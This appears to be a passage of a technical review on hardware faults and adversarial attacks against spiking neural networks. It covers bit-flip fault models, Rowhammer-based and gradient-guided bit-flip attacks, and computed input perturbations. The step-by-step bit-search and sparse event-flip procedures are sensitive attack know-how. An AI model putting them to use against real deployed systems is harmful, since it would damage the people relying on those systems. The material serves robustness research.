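The bit-flip formula fits laser faults in SRAM and Rowhammer, though Rowhammer can flip a given cell in only one direction. For the flash experiment, the formula would have to set the bit instead of flipping it. Gradual drift in a memristor is closer to a perturbed synapse than to a bit flip. A two-bit cell can also break the rule of one flip at a time, since moving from level 01 to the next level, 10, changes both bits.

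Saturated synapses are harder to match to a physical cause. Spyrou and colleagues set their weights to 10 or −10, values they describe as extreme compared with the trained weights. Bit flips could not produce these values in an 8-bit memory whose range fits the trained weights. With the example's step of 0.01, the largest weight the memory could hold is 1.27.

SpikeFI also distinguishes permanent from transient faults. By default, a permanent fault lasts for a whole input sample, while a transient fault lasts for only some of its time steps, after which the original weight returns. These terms describe only how long the fault lasts in the simulation, so a Rowhammer flip would count as permanent even if reloading the weights would repair it.

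### One flipped bit in the example neuron

The table shows how the example neuron (threshold 1, λ = 0.9, one input that fires at every step) responds when each of the eight bits flips and stays flipped.

| Flipped bit | Stored number | Weight | Spikes at steps | Spikes in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.20 | 7, 14 | 2 |
| 0 | 21 | 0.21 | 7, 14 | 2 |
| 1 | 22 | 0.22 | 6, 12, 18 | 3 |
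| 2 | 16 | 0.16 | 10, 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 28 | 0.28 | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.04 | none | 0 |
| 5 | 52 | 0.52 | every third step | 6 |
| 6 | 84 | 0.84 | every second step | 10 |
| 7 (sign) | −108 | −1.08 | none | 0 |

Flipping a higher bit generally does more damage because it changes the weight more. The result also depends on the bit's original value. Bits 2 and 4 were 1, so flipping them lowers the weight, and clearing bit 4 is enough to silence the neuron. In the experiments of Spyrou and colleagues, higher bits also had a greater effect on accuracy, although in their N-MNIST network even the lowest bit mattered for many connections.

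Flips of bit 4 and the sign bit both leave this neuron silent, but they would have different effects on a neuron with more inputs. Suppose a second input with weight 0.50 also fires at every step. Without a fault, the neuron fires ten times in 20 steps. If the first weight drops to 0.04, the second input still makes the neuron fire at every second step, so the output does not change. If the first connection is dead, the neuron fires six times. If the sign bit flips, the first input subtracts more than the second adds, and the neuron never fires.

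### How the threshold hides a fault

Flipping bit 0 raises the potential at every step, but the neuron still fires at the same steps. The threshold has masked the fault, so nothing downstream of the neuron can change. Flipping bit 2 also leaves two spikes, but they come at steps 10 and 20 instead of 7 and 14. This delay makes no difference in an output neuron, whose spikes the classifier only counts, but it may in a hidden neuron, because the next layer receives the spikes later.

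For this neuron and this input, any stored number from 16 to 21 gives two spikes in 20 steps. Any number up to 10 gives none, because the potential levels off at ten times the weight and never reaches 1. In *Revealing the Secrets of Spiking Neural Networks*, Caetano Garaffa, Aljuffri and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect in a digital neuron they designed for a study of information leaks. They simulated it with all 131,072 possible weights, and weights below 50 never produced an output spike, even at the highest input rate. A fault that moved a weight from 10 to 40 would therefore not change the output in that test. But their neuron had only one active input. In a network, many small weights add up, and the same fault could push the sum over the threshold.

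A masked fault can also leave the neuron closer to firing. At step 20, the potential of the example neuron is 0.937 without a fault and 0.984 with bit 0 flipped. An extra 0.02 at that step would make only the faulty neuron spike. So two disturbances that are harmless separately can change the output when combined.

Small changes in the number of spikes can also be harmful. Spyrou and colleagues tried to save time by ending a simulation early whenever the faulty layer's spikes hardly differed from normal. When they allowed a difference of one spike, they misclassified some damaging faults as harmless. They tested this on neurons that had stopped firing, but a weight fault that removes one spike would have the same effect on the next layer.

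### Repetition over time and across an image

A faulty weight adds the same error every time its input fires. If bit 6 stays flipped, the example neuron receives an extra 0.64 at each step and fires ten times. If the bit is wrong only at step 1, the neuron fires at steps 3, 10 and 17, one spike more than normal. If it is wrong only at step 7, the output does not change, because the neuron would have fired at that step anyway and the reset removes the excess.

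The difference between short and lasting faults is larger for the sign bit. A lasting flip stops the neuron from firing. A flip at step 1 alone drives the potential down to −1.08, but the potential recovers and the neuron still fires twice, though later, at steps 12 and 19.

Faults in the weights tend to matter more than equally large faults in the potential, because the leak and the reset soon erase faults in the potential. Conventional networks show a similar difference. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) keeps each weight fault in place for all the images in a test run, since a device typically loads its weights only once. Faults in a layer's intermediate results last for one image, because the next image's results overwrite them.

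A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and uses the same weights at every position, so one stored weight also serves many neurons. A filter of 5 × 5 weights has 24 × 24 positions on a 28 × 28 image, so one faulty weight affects the input sums of up to 576 neurons. Over 20 steps, the error can enter those sums up to 11,520 times, depending on how many of the inputs fire. In a fully connected layer, the same fault would directly affect only one neuron.

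Spyrou and colleagues didn't measure this effect, because their synapse experiments covered only the connections from the last hidden layer to the output layer, which is fully connected. A fault in a shared weight could be considerably worse than their results suggest, or the network could tolerate it because the fault shifts many neurons in the same way. Finding out would require a test on a convolutional layer.

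A bias fault can have a wider effect than a weight fault, because a convolutional layer adds the same bias to every output of a filter, whatever the input. In the conventional image classifiers that *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* examines, weights take 8 bits and biases take 32. The expected squared change in the network's output scores was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a random flip in a typical bias array as for one in a typical weight array. In an SNN with biases, such a fault would act even when the input is silent, so a large bias error might keep every neuron of a filter firing or silent. However, the measured ratios come from conventional networks and may not hold for spiking ones.

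### What a simulated fault leaves open

SpikeFI changes a weight just before the simulated layer uses it and restores the original value afterwards. This let Spyrou and colleagues test every connection to the output layer one at a time. The N-MNIST network took 9,240 runs, with eleven faults for each of the 840 connections: one dead, two saturated and eight with a flipped bit. They point out that when faults are modelled at this level, they don't need to know the physical cause, and the results don't depend on one chip design. This helps reliability engineers, because cosmic rays, manufacturing defects and ageing can cause faults anywhere.

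Even if the simulation identifies bit 6 of a certain weight as the most damaging target, an attacker still needs a physical way to reach that memory. In DRAM, the cell storing that bit must be one of the few that can flip, and it must flip from 0 to 1. Rowhammer also does not give full control over the number of flips, as *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* notes, so hitting the chosen bit may corrupt others. In flash, the laser pulse must coincide with the read. A short fault must also occur at the right time step. In the example, flipping bit 6 at step 1 adds a spike, while the same flip at step 7 has no effect.

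Sorrentino and colleagues tested whether faults in memristive hardware make it easier to reconstruct typical inputs from a trained network, a process known as model inversion. Using a software model of the hardware and four datasets, they disturbed the weights, the neurons' thresholds and the spikes in turn. Disturbing the thresholds made the reconstructed images up to 51.8% more similar to real ones, by a standard measure of image similarity, while noise in the weights made the reconstructions worse.

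They don't assume that an attacker could produce all these disturbances equally well. They distinguish ordinary memristor imperfections from hardware failures, and both from settings they deliberately vary in simulation to isolate an effect. They say they aim to find out how the state of the hardware affects leakage, not to demonstrate fault injection on a particular chip. Physical fault injection might cause some of the same disturbances, but they think the attacker's control over them and the cost would depend on the hardware and the method.

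## Random weight faults compared with chosen bit flips

A spiking digit classifier can have tens of thousands of wrong bits in its weights and still recognise digits almost as well as before. Conventional networks also tolerate many random flips, but an attacker who picks the right bits can often reduce a network's accuracy to chance with fewer than 20 flips. It is less clear whether spiking networks are as vulnerable to chosen flips. Most researchers who tested weight faults on SNNs flipped bits at random or one at a time, and those who chose their bits worked mainly on conventional networks.

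### Random flips in digit classifiers

Much of the evidence on random flips comes from efforts to build cheaper or more reliable chips. In *SparkXD*, Putra, Hanif and Shafique (2021) wanted to save energy by running DRAM at a lower voltage, which makes it misread some bits. This voltage fault affects only the stored weights, not the neurons' thresholds. They simulated voltages as low as 1.025 V, compared with the usual 1.35 V, and distributed the resulting errors uniformly at random over the memory. Their networks resemble Diehl and Cook's, with 400 to 3,600 excitatory neurons that learn by STDP. They tested them on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong bits rose, and errors in the most significant bits could reduce it severely, while errors in the lower bits had little effect.

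*EnforceSNN* (2023) reports that accuracy in a 900-neuron MNIST network dropped by no more than 3% when one stored bit in 100 was wrong. The network has 705,600 weights, because each of the 784 pixels connects to every neuron. At eight bits per weight, that error rate flips about 56,000 bits and affects nearly 8% of the weights. Networks retrained with simulated errors lost no accuracy at error rates up to one bit in 1,000.

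The number format explains some of this. The 8-bit weights in *EnforceSNN* have a step of 1/64, and training keeps them between 0 and 1. Flipping any one of six bits changes a weight by at most 0.5. Flipping either of the other two can push it well outside the trained range, because the sign bit subtracts 2 and the other bit normally adds 1.

Flips that raise a weight do more harm than flips that lower it, according to *SoftSNN* (Putra, Hanif and Shafique, 2022), because a neuron with inflated weights fires too often and wins for images of every class. In the paper's simulations of particle strikes on the registers that hold the weights next to the neurons, the same fault rate gave different accuracies depending on where the faults fell. Placement also mattered in *ReSpawn* (2021), where taking the faulty memory cells into account when placing the weights raised the accuracy of a 900-neuron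 MNIST network by up to 70% without retraining.

Random faults severely reduce accuracy at high enough rates. The particle-strike tests went up to a fault rate of 0.1, and protective circuits improved accuracy by up to 80% on MNIST and 47% on Fashion MNIST. If these are percentage points, the unprotected MNIST classifier was at most 20% accurate in the worst case. But the loss can't be attributed to weight faults alone, because the simulated strikes could also disable parts of the neurons, including the reset, without which a neuron fires continuously.

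The results for 32-bit floating-point weights are harder to explain. *EnforceSNN* reports that on MNIST they generally withstood an error rate of one in 100 better than 8-bit weights did. At that rate, each neuron should have about eight weights whose highest exponent bit has flipped, which makes them extremely large. A spiking neuron partly limits the damage because it can fire only once per step however large its input, whereas a conventional neuron passes the huge value on. But accuracy should still collapse when every neuron is affected. Perhaps the simulation clips the weights to the range from 0 to 1 that the learning rule enforces. If so, hardware that doesn't clip them would be less tolerant of errors than these results suggest.

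### Single faults in event-camera networks

Spyrou and colleagues tested convolutional SNNs that they had trained directly on event-camera recordings. Their N-MNIST network, a spiking version of LeNet-5, has three convolutional and two fully connected layers and reaches 97.8% accuracy. Their DVS Gestures network has two convolutional and two fully connected layers and reaches 86.4% accuracy on recordings shortened from 6 seconds to 1.5.

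Weight faults were injected one at a time into the connections to the output layer, 840 in the first network and 5,632 in the second. When the fault set the weight to zero or −10, only a few connections mattered, and the loss was usually small. A weight of +10 did more damage because it makes the output neuron fire easily, possibly at every step. Bit flips did more damage when they hit higher bit positions.

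The results appear as coloured maps with one square per connection, without an average loss. The N-MNIST network may also be only slightly sensitive to flips in its lowest bits. SpikeFI lets users choose how large a loss counts as critical, so a low-bit flip counted as critical may have changed the answer for only a few of the 10,000 test recordings.

Testing every single fault also finds the flip that an attacker would choose if only one were possible. Testing every pair of flips would take much longer. The 840 connections hold 6,720 bits, which make about 22.6 million pairs. Each run took 1.67 seconds on average, so testing them all would take over 14 months.

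Among neuron faults, a neuron that fired constantly did far more harm than one that never fired. When a neuron in the output layer of the N-MNIST network fired constantly, the network always predicted that neuron's class, and accuracy fell to about 10%. A dead output neuron lowered accuracy by only about 10% because the network lost a single class. The same network was insensitive to neuron faults in its first two layers, and only 2% of the neurons in its third layer were critical. The gesture network was also vulnerable in its first convolutional layer.

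Spyrou and colleagues also varied the thresholds of single neurons. This indirectly tests the effect of scaling all of a neuron's incoming weights by the same factor, because the refractory effect in their model scales with the threshold too. The N-MNIST network began to lose accuracy when an output neuron's threshold fell to about 40% of its normal value or rose above 200%. An output neuron in this network can therefore have all its incoming weights halved or more than doubled with little effect. The gesture network lost accuracy even after small threshold changes.

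A network can also learn to compensate for faults present from the start of training. Spyrou and colleagues placed faults of random types in neurons and connections outside the output layer, then trained the N-MNIST network. With up to 100 faults, the network learned more slowly but reached its normal accuracy; with more faults, its final accuracy fell. Because the experiment mixed neuron and connection faults, it doesn't show how many weight faults alone the network could tolerate.

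| Source | Network and data | Faults | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EnforceSNN* | 900 neurons, STDP, MNIST | 1% of weight bits | Loss of at most 3% |
| *EnforceSNN* | The same kind of network, retrained with errors; MNIST and Fashion MNIST | Up to 0.1% of weight bits | No loss |
| Spyrou and colleagues | Convolutional, N-MNIST (97.8%) and DVS Gestures (86.4%) | One connection to the output layer dead or at −10 | Mostly small losses, at few connections |
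| Spyrou and colleagues | Convolutional, N-MNIST | Up to 100 mixed faults before training | Normal accuracy, slower learning |

Researchers could use SpikingJET, a similar tool for networks built with another library, snnTorch, to check whether these patterns depend on the training software. According to Spyrou and colleagues, SpikingJET does not support transient faults or faults injected before training.

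### How a gradient-guided search picks its bits

Tests with random faults show how chance errors would affect a device. An attacker can do much more damage by using the network's gradients to find the most harmful bits to flip. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) introduced such a search for conventional networks with quantised weights.

The attack is white-box. The attacker needs the weights and a small batch of test images, 128 or 256 by default, but not the training data or the correct labels. The attack uses the undamaged network's answers as targets, and the loss measures how far the damaged network departs from them. The search repeats four steps.

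1. Run the batch through the network and calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to every stored bit.
2. In each layer, flip the bit with the largest gradient, measure the new loss, and restore the bit.
3. Compare the losses from these trials and permanently flip the bit in the layer that gave the highest one.
4. Start again with the damaged network, until it does no better than guessing or the attacker reaches a set number of rounds.

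The bit gradients follow from the formula for an 8-bit weight. Raising bit i from 0 to 1 changes the weight by Δ·2ⁱ, so

∂L/∂bᵢ = Δ·2ⁱ·∂L/∂w

where L is the loss. For the sign bit the factor is −Δ·2⁷. A flip is useful only if it moves the bit in the direction that raises the loss, so the attacker flips a 0 if its gradient is positive and a 1 if its gradient is negative.

The weight of 0.20 from the earlier example is stored as 00010100 with a step of 0.01. If ∂L/∂w is −0.5, the loss rises as the weight falls. The flips that lower this weight are clearing bit 2, clearing bit 4 and setting the sign bit. Their predicted effects on the loss are increases of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.64 respectively, so the search would try the sign bit.

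These predictions assume that the loss changes at a constant rate as the weight changes. Flipping the sign bit makes a very large change to the weight, so the second step measures the loss instead of relying on the gradient. The attacker also has to recalculate the gradients after each flip, because each flip affects how much damage the next one does.

Rakin and colleagues tested the search on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, so random guessing is right 0.1% of the time. The table gives the median number of flips, over five trials, that brought accuracy below 0.2%.

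| Conventional network | Stored weight bits | Accuracy before the attack (8-bit weights) | Chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

In the paper's main result, 13 chosen bit flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% (measured before quantisation) to 0.1%. In the same network, 100 random flips lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The larger ResNets needed slightly fewer chosen flips than the smallest, so extra weights did not protect them.

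Storing weights in fewer bits did not protect networks from chosen bit flips. Rakin and colleagues attacked four networks with 4-, 6- and 8-bit weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Most runs needed fewer than 20 flips, though one needed 50, and the number had no clear relation to the bit width. Floating-point weights were much more vulnerable, since flipping the highest exponent bit of a single random weight was enough to break ResNet-18.

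Twenty chosen flips in the first layer cut VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.06%, but 20 in the last layer left it at 84.61%. Rakin and colleagues suggest that later layers multiply an early error, although in ResNets the chosen flips were spread more evenly across layers.

If the same were true of SNNs, testing only the connections to the output layer, as Spyrou and colleagues did, would miss the most vulnerable connections. Their neuron-fault results suggest the opposite, with the greatest sensitivity at or near the output. But those were single faults chosen without regard to the loss, and a spiking neuron's output can't grow without limit as an error passes through it. Settling the question would require applying chosen flips to an SNN layer by layer.

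### Flips that the memory allows

The 2019 search assumes that the attacker can flip any chosen bit. With Rowhammer, only some cells can flip, and *DeepHammer* (2020) builds this restriction into the search. It ranks the weight bits by gradient, then looks for a place in memory where a flippable cell would hold a highly ranked bit. It chooses its targets from the bits for which it finds such a place.

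*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* compares both methods with a newer attack, CoarseHammer, on the same simulated memory. The attacker has mapped one gibibyte of DRAM with between 0.01 and 10 flippable bits per million, and the targets are six conventional image and speech classifiers. The 2019 search never reduced a network to chance accuracy at any of these rates, because it chooses the bits to flip without accounting for which memory cells can flip. DeepHammer flipped its chosen bits but never reduced a network to chance accuracy at the lowest rate, while CoarseHammer did so in up to 84% of runs.

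CoarseHammer needs neither the weights nor any data. It targets small groups of high-precision numbers, mainly the 32-bit biases, and works with a flip in any of their bits, so its flips are in effect random within a region the attacker has chosen. When every flip was guaranteed to succeed, the median successful run needed between two and 14 flips, depending on the network. Spreading 64 random flips over all parameters left the median accuracy of five of the six networks almost unchanged. The sixth network stores nearly a tenth of its bits in 32-bit numbers, so random flips hit those numbers more often.

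B3FA, another attack in the comparison, needs no data. It reads part of the weights through a side channel and guesses the missing bits by choosing the values that give each weight the smallest magnitude. It then targets the sign bits of large weights in the filters whose weights are largest on average. In the simulated memory, where few of the selected bits could flip, every run lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. These results give little indication of how much damage the attack would do if it could flip all the selected bits.

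The comparison comes from the paper that proposed CoarseHammer, and its main test counts an attack as successful only if accuracy falls to the level of guessing. When a relative loss of 10% was enough, DeepHammer did better in four of the 24 combinations of network and memory. But CoarseHammer also worked on a real desktop computer with built-in Rowhammer protection. With 16 prepared memory pages, the median accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.9% to 9.3% for ResNet-18 and from 96.1% to 21.6% for ResNet-50.

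The attack also works on networks that are still training, even though training makes a list of chosen weight bits out of date. In one test, each victim network kept learning for 50 rounds while the attacker flipped up to four bits per round. Four of the six networks dropped to chance-level accuracy in every run. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 recovered part of their accuracy between flips, but their mean accuracy ended at 16.4% and 24.6%.

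CoarseHammer has no obvious target in an SNN. Venceslai and colleagues, for example, stored both weights and biases in eight bits, which removes the difference in precision that the attack exploits. Thresholds and leak factors could be targets instead if a chip stores them as longer numbers, but attacking them would differ from attacking weights and would need its own tests.

### Thirty chosen flips in NeuroAttack

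Venceslai and colleagues came closest to running a gradient-guided bit search on spiking networks. They looked for the weights most worth corrupting before designing the input pattern that triggers their attack. They used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons (95.54% accuracy) and a version of LeNet (99.05%), both MNIST classifiers with 8-bit weights and biases.

In the random test, every weight had the same probability of a flip, set at 20 levels from 0 to 95%, and results were averaged over five runs at each level. The fully connected network lost much of its accuracy even at low probabilities, while LeNet lost less. But the same probability flips far more bits in the fully connected network, whose layer sizes imply about 2.4 million parameters, compared with 370,000 for LeNet. If the levels are evenly spaced, the lowest one above zero flips about 120,000 bits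 in the fully connected network and 18,000 in LeNet.

Their search differs slightly from the 2019 version. In each round, it takes the parameter with the largest gradient in the whole network, flips whichever of its bits reduces accuracy most, and excludes that parameter from later rounds. About 30 flips destroyed the accuracy of both MNIST networks. Four flips reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 from 79% to about 10%, the level of guessing.

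The contrast with random flips is large but not well controlled, because the random test goes from no flips straight to many thousands, skipping 30. The comparison by Rakin and colleagues is better controlled, with 100 random flips against 13 chosen ones in the same network.

A bigger problem is that the weight analysis seems to concern conventional networks. Venceslai and colleagues present it as a study of SNN resilience, but they describe neurons with continuous outputs and use the gradients of ordinary training. They argue that their findings also apply to an SNN converted from a conventional network, because each converted neuron's firing rate represents the original activation.

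The argument is reasonable for moderate changes. Suppose an activation of 1 corresponds to a spike at each of the 50 steps. An activation of 0.3 then becomes 15 spikes, and a flip that lowers it to 0.1 reduces that to about 5. The next layer receives roughly the same signal in both networks.

The correspondence fails for very large activations and very small changes. If one flip raises the activation to 1.2 and another raises it to 1.7, the conventional network passes on two different values, but the spiking neuron fires 50 times in both cases. A chosen flip that works by producing a very large activation could therefore do less damage after conversion, and a different bit might become the best target. A change of less than one fiftieth may not alter the spike count. Some of the 30 flips would probably still harm the converted network, but breaking it could take more or fewer flips.

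### Searching a directly trained SNN

No gradient-guided bit search on a directly trained SNN appears to have been published. The search itself would need few changes, but it would have to use surrogate gradients and add up each weight's influence over all time steps. For one weight, the gradient is

∂L/∂w = Σₜ δ[t]·S[t]

where S[t] is 1 if the weight's input fires at step t, and δ[t] is the effect on the loss of a small change in the receiving neuron's potential at that step. That effect includes later steps, because part of the potential carries over. The attacker calculates δ by working backwards from the last step and using the surrogate slope wherever the calculation passes through a spike. The bit gradient is then Δ·2ⁱ times this sum, or −Δ·2⁷ times it for the sign bit.

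The example neuron has a weight of 0.20, a threshold of 1, and an input that fires at all 20 steps. If the attacker's objective is the number of output spikes, the arctangent surrogate with α = 2 gives a gradient of about 42.6 spikes per unit of weight, with the reset times treated as fixed. The table compares the changes in spike count predicted from this gradient with the actual changes.

| Flipped bit | Change in weight | Predicted change in spikes | Actual change |
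|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.01 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.02 | +0.9 | +1 |
| 2 | −0.04 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.08 | +3.4 | +2 |
| 4 | −0.16 | −6.8 | −2 |
| 5 | +0.32 | +13.6 | +4 |
| 6 | +0.64 | +27.2 | +8 |
| 7 (sign) | −1.28 | −54.5 | −2 |

The predictions correctly rank the flips that raise the weight but greatly overstate the larger effects. The neuron has only two spikes to lose, so clearing bit 4 does as much damage as flipping the sign bit, even though the effect predicted from the gradient is eight times as large for the sign bit.

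A gradient-based search can also miss effective flips in weights that feed normally silent neurons. With a weight of 0.02, such a neuron's potential never exceeds 0.2, where the surrogate slope is small, so the gradient is only about 14.6 spikes per unit of weight. Flipping bit 6 is predicted to add about nine spikes and actually adds ten. The same flip in the original neuron adds only eight, although its predicted effect is nearly three times as large. A search that tried only the bit with the largest gradient in each layer would therefore pick the less effective flip. Testing several candidates per layer, including some that feed silent neurons, would probably work better.

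Randomness would make the trial flips less reliable. With Poisson encoding, a flip may appear harmful only because of an unlucky spike train. The noisy neuron model in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* adds random noise to the membrane potential at every step, which would cause the same problem. The attacker could reuse the same random numbers in every trial or average over several runs. Reusing them takes less computation, but the chosen bits might then work only for those particular spike trains.

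## Input noise computed to change the predicted class

An attacker who can't reach a chip's memory may still alter its input, and a very small change can be enough to change the predicted class if the attacker uses a gradient to choose where to make it. In *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025) attacked a spiking network that classified 94.72% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. They changed each colour value by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range, and reached an attack success rate of 100%. Such attacks target only the network's final answer, unlike Spike-PTSD, which drives chosen neurons inside the network.

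### Random noise and computed noise

Few studies seem to have directly measured the effect of adding random noise to a spiking network's input. Poisson encoding is the closest substitute because it replaces each pixel value with random spikes. When Lun and colleagues trained the same architecture on Poisson-encoded photographs, its accuracy was 76.98%, nearly 18 percentage points lower than with direct encoding.

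This random noise is much larger than the computed noise. Over the four time steps used, a pixel of brightness 0.6 produces an average of 0.6 spikes per step, with a standard deviation of about 0.24, or 62/255. The computed noise never exceeded 8/255. The comparison is imperfect because the Poisson network was trained on noisy input and could have adapted to it.

The example neuron (threshold 1, λ = 0.9) shows why computed noise is much more effective than random noise. Suppose it receives ten directly encoded pixels, each with a weight of 0.08 or −0.08, and their weighted sum is 0.20 at every step. As before, it fires twice in 20 steps. An attacker who can change each pixel by 8/255 raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers the others. This adds 0.025 to the sum, and the neuron fires three times. If each pixel instead moves up or down at random by the same amount, the neuron fires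 a third time only when at least eight of the ten pixels move in the direction that raises the sum, which has a probability of about 5%.

The difference in effect between computed and random noise grows with the number of inputs. If n inputs have equal influence, computed changes to all of them have n times the effect of changing one. Random changes largely cancel, so their combined effect is typically only √n times that of one change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so computed noise should have about 55 times the effect of random noise of the same amplitude, as long as the network responds roughly linearly.

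### One gradient step or many

The attacker looks for the change δ that does most to raise the network's loss L, which measures how far its answer f is from the correct label y:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input and ε is the budget, the largest change the attacker allows. This version is untargeted because any wrong class counts as success. A targeted attack would instead lower the loss for one particular wrong class.

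The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves the problem approximately in one step:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∂L/∂x)

The attack changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 8/255, a pixel of 0.600 becomes 0.631 if the loss gradient for that pixel is positive and 0.569 if the gradient is negative.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

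xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α·sign(∂L/∂xₖ))

The projection Π moves any pixel that exceeds the budget back to the budget's limit. Repetition helps because the gradient describes the network's response only near the current input. Some versions start from random noise within the budget, which does little harm by itself.

Lun and colleagues applied both methods to their directly encoded CIFAR-10 network, using the surrogate gradient from its training. With a noise budget of 2/255, the single-step attack succeeded in 38.21% of cases and the repeated-step attack in 66.74%. With 8/255, the rates were 52.36% and 99.81%.

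### Choosing a slope for the firing step

Both methods need a derivative through every spiking neuron, but the firing step doesn't have a useful one. The attacker substitutes a surrogate gradient, as developers do in training. A deployed network doesn't use the surrogate to compute its answers, so an attacker who has copied all the weights may still not know which surrogate the developers used.

Even if an attacker knows which surrogate gradient was used in training, it may be a poor choice for an attack. A surrogate with a narrow peak gives almost no gradient for neurons far from their threshold. A wide one gives those neurons a larger gradient but approximates the neuron's actual step function less accurately. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) tested seven surrogates and found that the choice greatly affected attack success.

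Lun and colleagues measured how large the effect can be. The network in the table was trained with a rectangular surrogate of width 1, which has a constant slope near the threshold and zero slope elsewhere. Every attack used FGSM with a budget of 8/255.

| Surrogate used in the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Rectangle, width 0.5 | 27.20% |
| Triangle | 41.29% |
| Rectangle, width 1 (as in training) | 52.36% |
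| Rectangle, width 2 | 64.13% |
| Arctangent | 68.56% |
| Potential-dependent | 79.56% |

The last row is their own method, the potential-dependent surrogate gradient. It sets the width of the curve from the membrane potentials that the attacker observes while running the network. The derivation starts by pushing a neuron's potential up and down by a random amount and checking whether its output changes. Averaging over normally distributed pushes gives a bell curve:

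slope = 1/(√(2π)·σ) · exp(−(V − θ − b)²/(2σ²))

θ is the threshold, σ is the standard deviation of the membrane potentials, and b shifts the peak to the right. The shift is necessary because most neurons are silent most of the time, with potentials below the threshold. Without it, the attack would concentrate on making silent neurons fire and neglect those it could silence. Lun and colleagues set b to half of σ.

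At step 6, the example neuron has a potential of 0.937, and the formula gives a slope of 0.66 if σ is 0.5 and 1.43 if σ is 0.2. At step 1, where the potential is 0.2, the slope is 0.09 if σ is 0.5 and less than 0.0001 if σ is 0.2. The wider curve, with σ at 0.5, therefore still gives the attacker some information about a neuron far from firing, while the narrower one gives practically none.

### Binary events and the size of a change

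Event-camera recordings present a second obstacle. Lun and colleagues divided each recording into ten time bins and stored a 1 wherever a pixel registered at least one event of a given sign. Many neuromorphic chips accept only such binary input. A gradient may indicate that a value should rise by 0.03, but the attacker can only leave a 0 unchanged or change it to a 1.

Earlier attacks converted the gradient into whole events in different ways. *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) used the gradient to set the probabilities of random flips. *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision* (Büchel, Lenz and colleagues, 2021) adapted a method designed for images, which makes a few large changes, and rounded the result to 0s and 1s.

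Binary input also changes how an attacker keeps the noise small. Every change has size 1, so the attacker limits the number of flips instead of the amplitude of each change. Attacks that move existing events without adding or deleting any need a third kind of limit.

| What the budget limits | Typical input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any value | Images, event counts | 8/255 per colour value |
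| Number of events added or deleted | Binary recordings | 800 flips |
| Timing changes: largest shift, total shift or number of events moved | Binary recordings, event counts | 2,000 events moved |

Percentages from different attacks are hard to compare because their denominators differ. An N-MNIST recording has 34 × 34 pixels and two event signs, or 23,120 positions over ten time bins, so changing 400 positions affects 1.7% of them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*, instead count 400 moved events as 14.2% of the spikes in such a recording. This percentage is higher because most positions are empty.

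### Adding and deleting events

Lun and colleagues designed the sparse dynamic attack for binary recordings. Like Rakin and colleagues' bit search, it uses gradients to select candidate changes and then tests their actual effect. It measures progress by the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class.

1. Calculate the gradient of the margin with respect to every position, and keep those where the only possible flip should reduce the margin.
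2. Take the ten positions with the largest gradients, flip each one separately, and measure how the margin changes.
3. Keep all flips that reduce the margin. If the predicted class hasn't changed, repeat with 20 candidates, then 30, and so on.
4. Once the class is wrong, rank the flips by their measured effect and undo the weakest ones for as long as the answer stays wrong.

The last step removes flips that looked useful at first but that later flips made unnecessary. The attacker uses a binary search to find how many flips they can undo, instead of testing every possible number.

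Lun and colleagues ran the attack on 100 correctly classified recordings from each of three datasets. CIFAR10-DVS consists of event-camera recordings of CIFAR-10 images. The attack eventually succeeded on every recording.

| Dataset | Median flips | Mean flips | Success with fewer than 200 flips | Success with fewer than 800 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 171 | 207 | 63% | 99% |
| DVS Gestures | 769.5 | 1,732 | 21% | 52% |
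| CIFAR10-DVS | 303 | 458 | 38% | 82% |

The main reported result is 82% success on CIFAR10-DVS after flipping 800 of the 327,680 input positions (0.24%). Gesture recordings have the same number of positions but were harder to attack, and the gap between the median and mean number of flips suggests that some recordings needed several thousand.

Testing each flip and undoing the weakest ones accounted for much of the improvement on CIFAR10-DVS. A version that used only the largest gradients needed a median of 450 flips and succeeded in 69% of cases under the 800-flip limit. With no limit on flips, SpikeFool, the rounding attack by Büchel and colleagues, also succeeded on every recording but needed a median of 491.

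Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2025), in *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks*, report still smaller percentages. Their attack optimises the input spikes themselves, which they call working in the spiking domain. It succeeded on every recording the network had originally classified correctly, with average changes between 0.0018% and 0.0585%.

These averages are percentages of all combinations of pixel and time step, including the empty ones, so they depend on how finely the attacker divides time. In an N-MNIST recording, 0.0585% would be about 14 flips with ten time steps and about 406 with 300. The percentages therefore don't show that this attack needs fewer flips than the one by Lun and colleagues. The 100% success rate is easier to interpret, though the sparse dynamic attack also reached it when the number of flips was unlimited.

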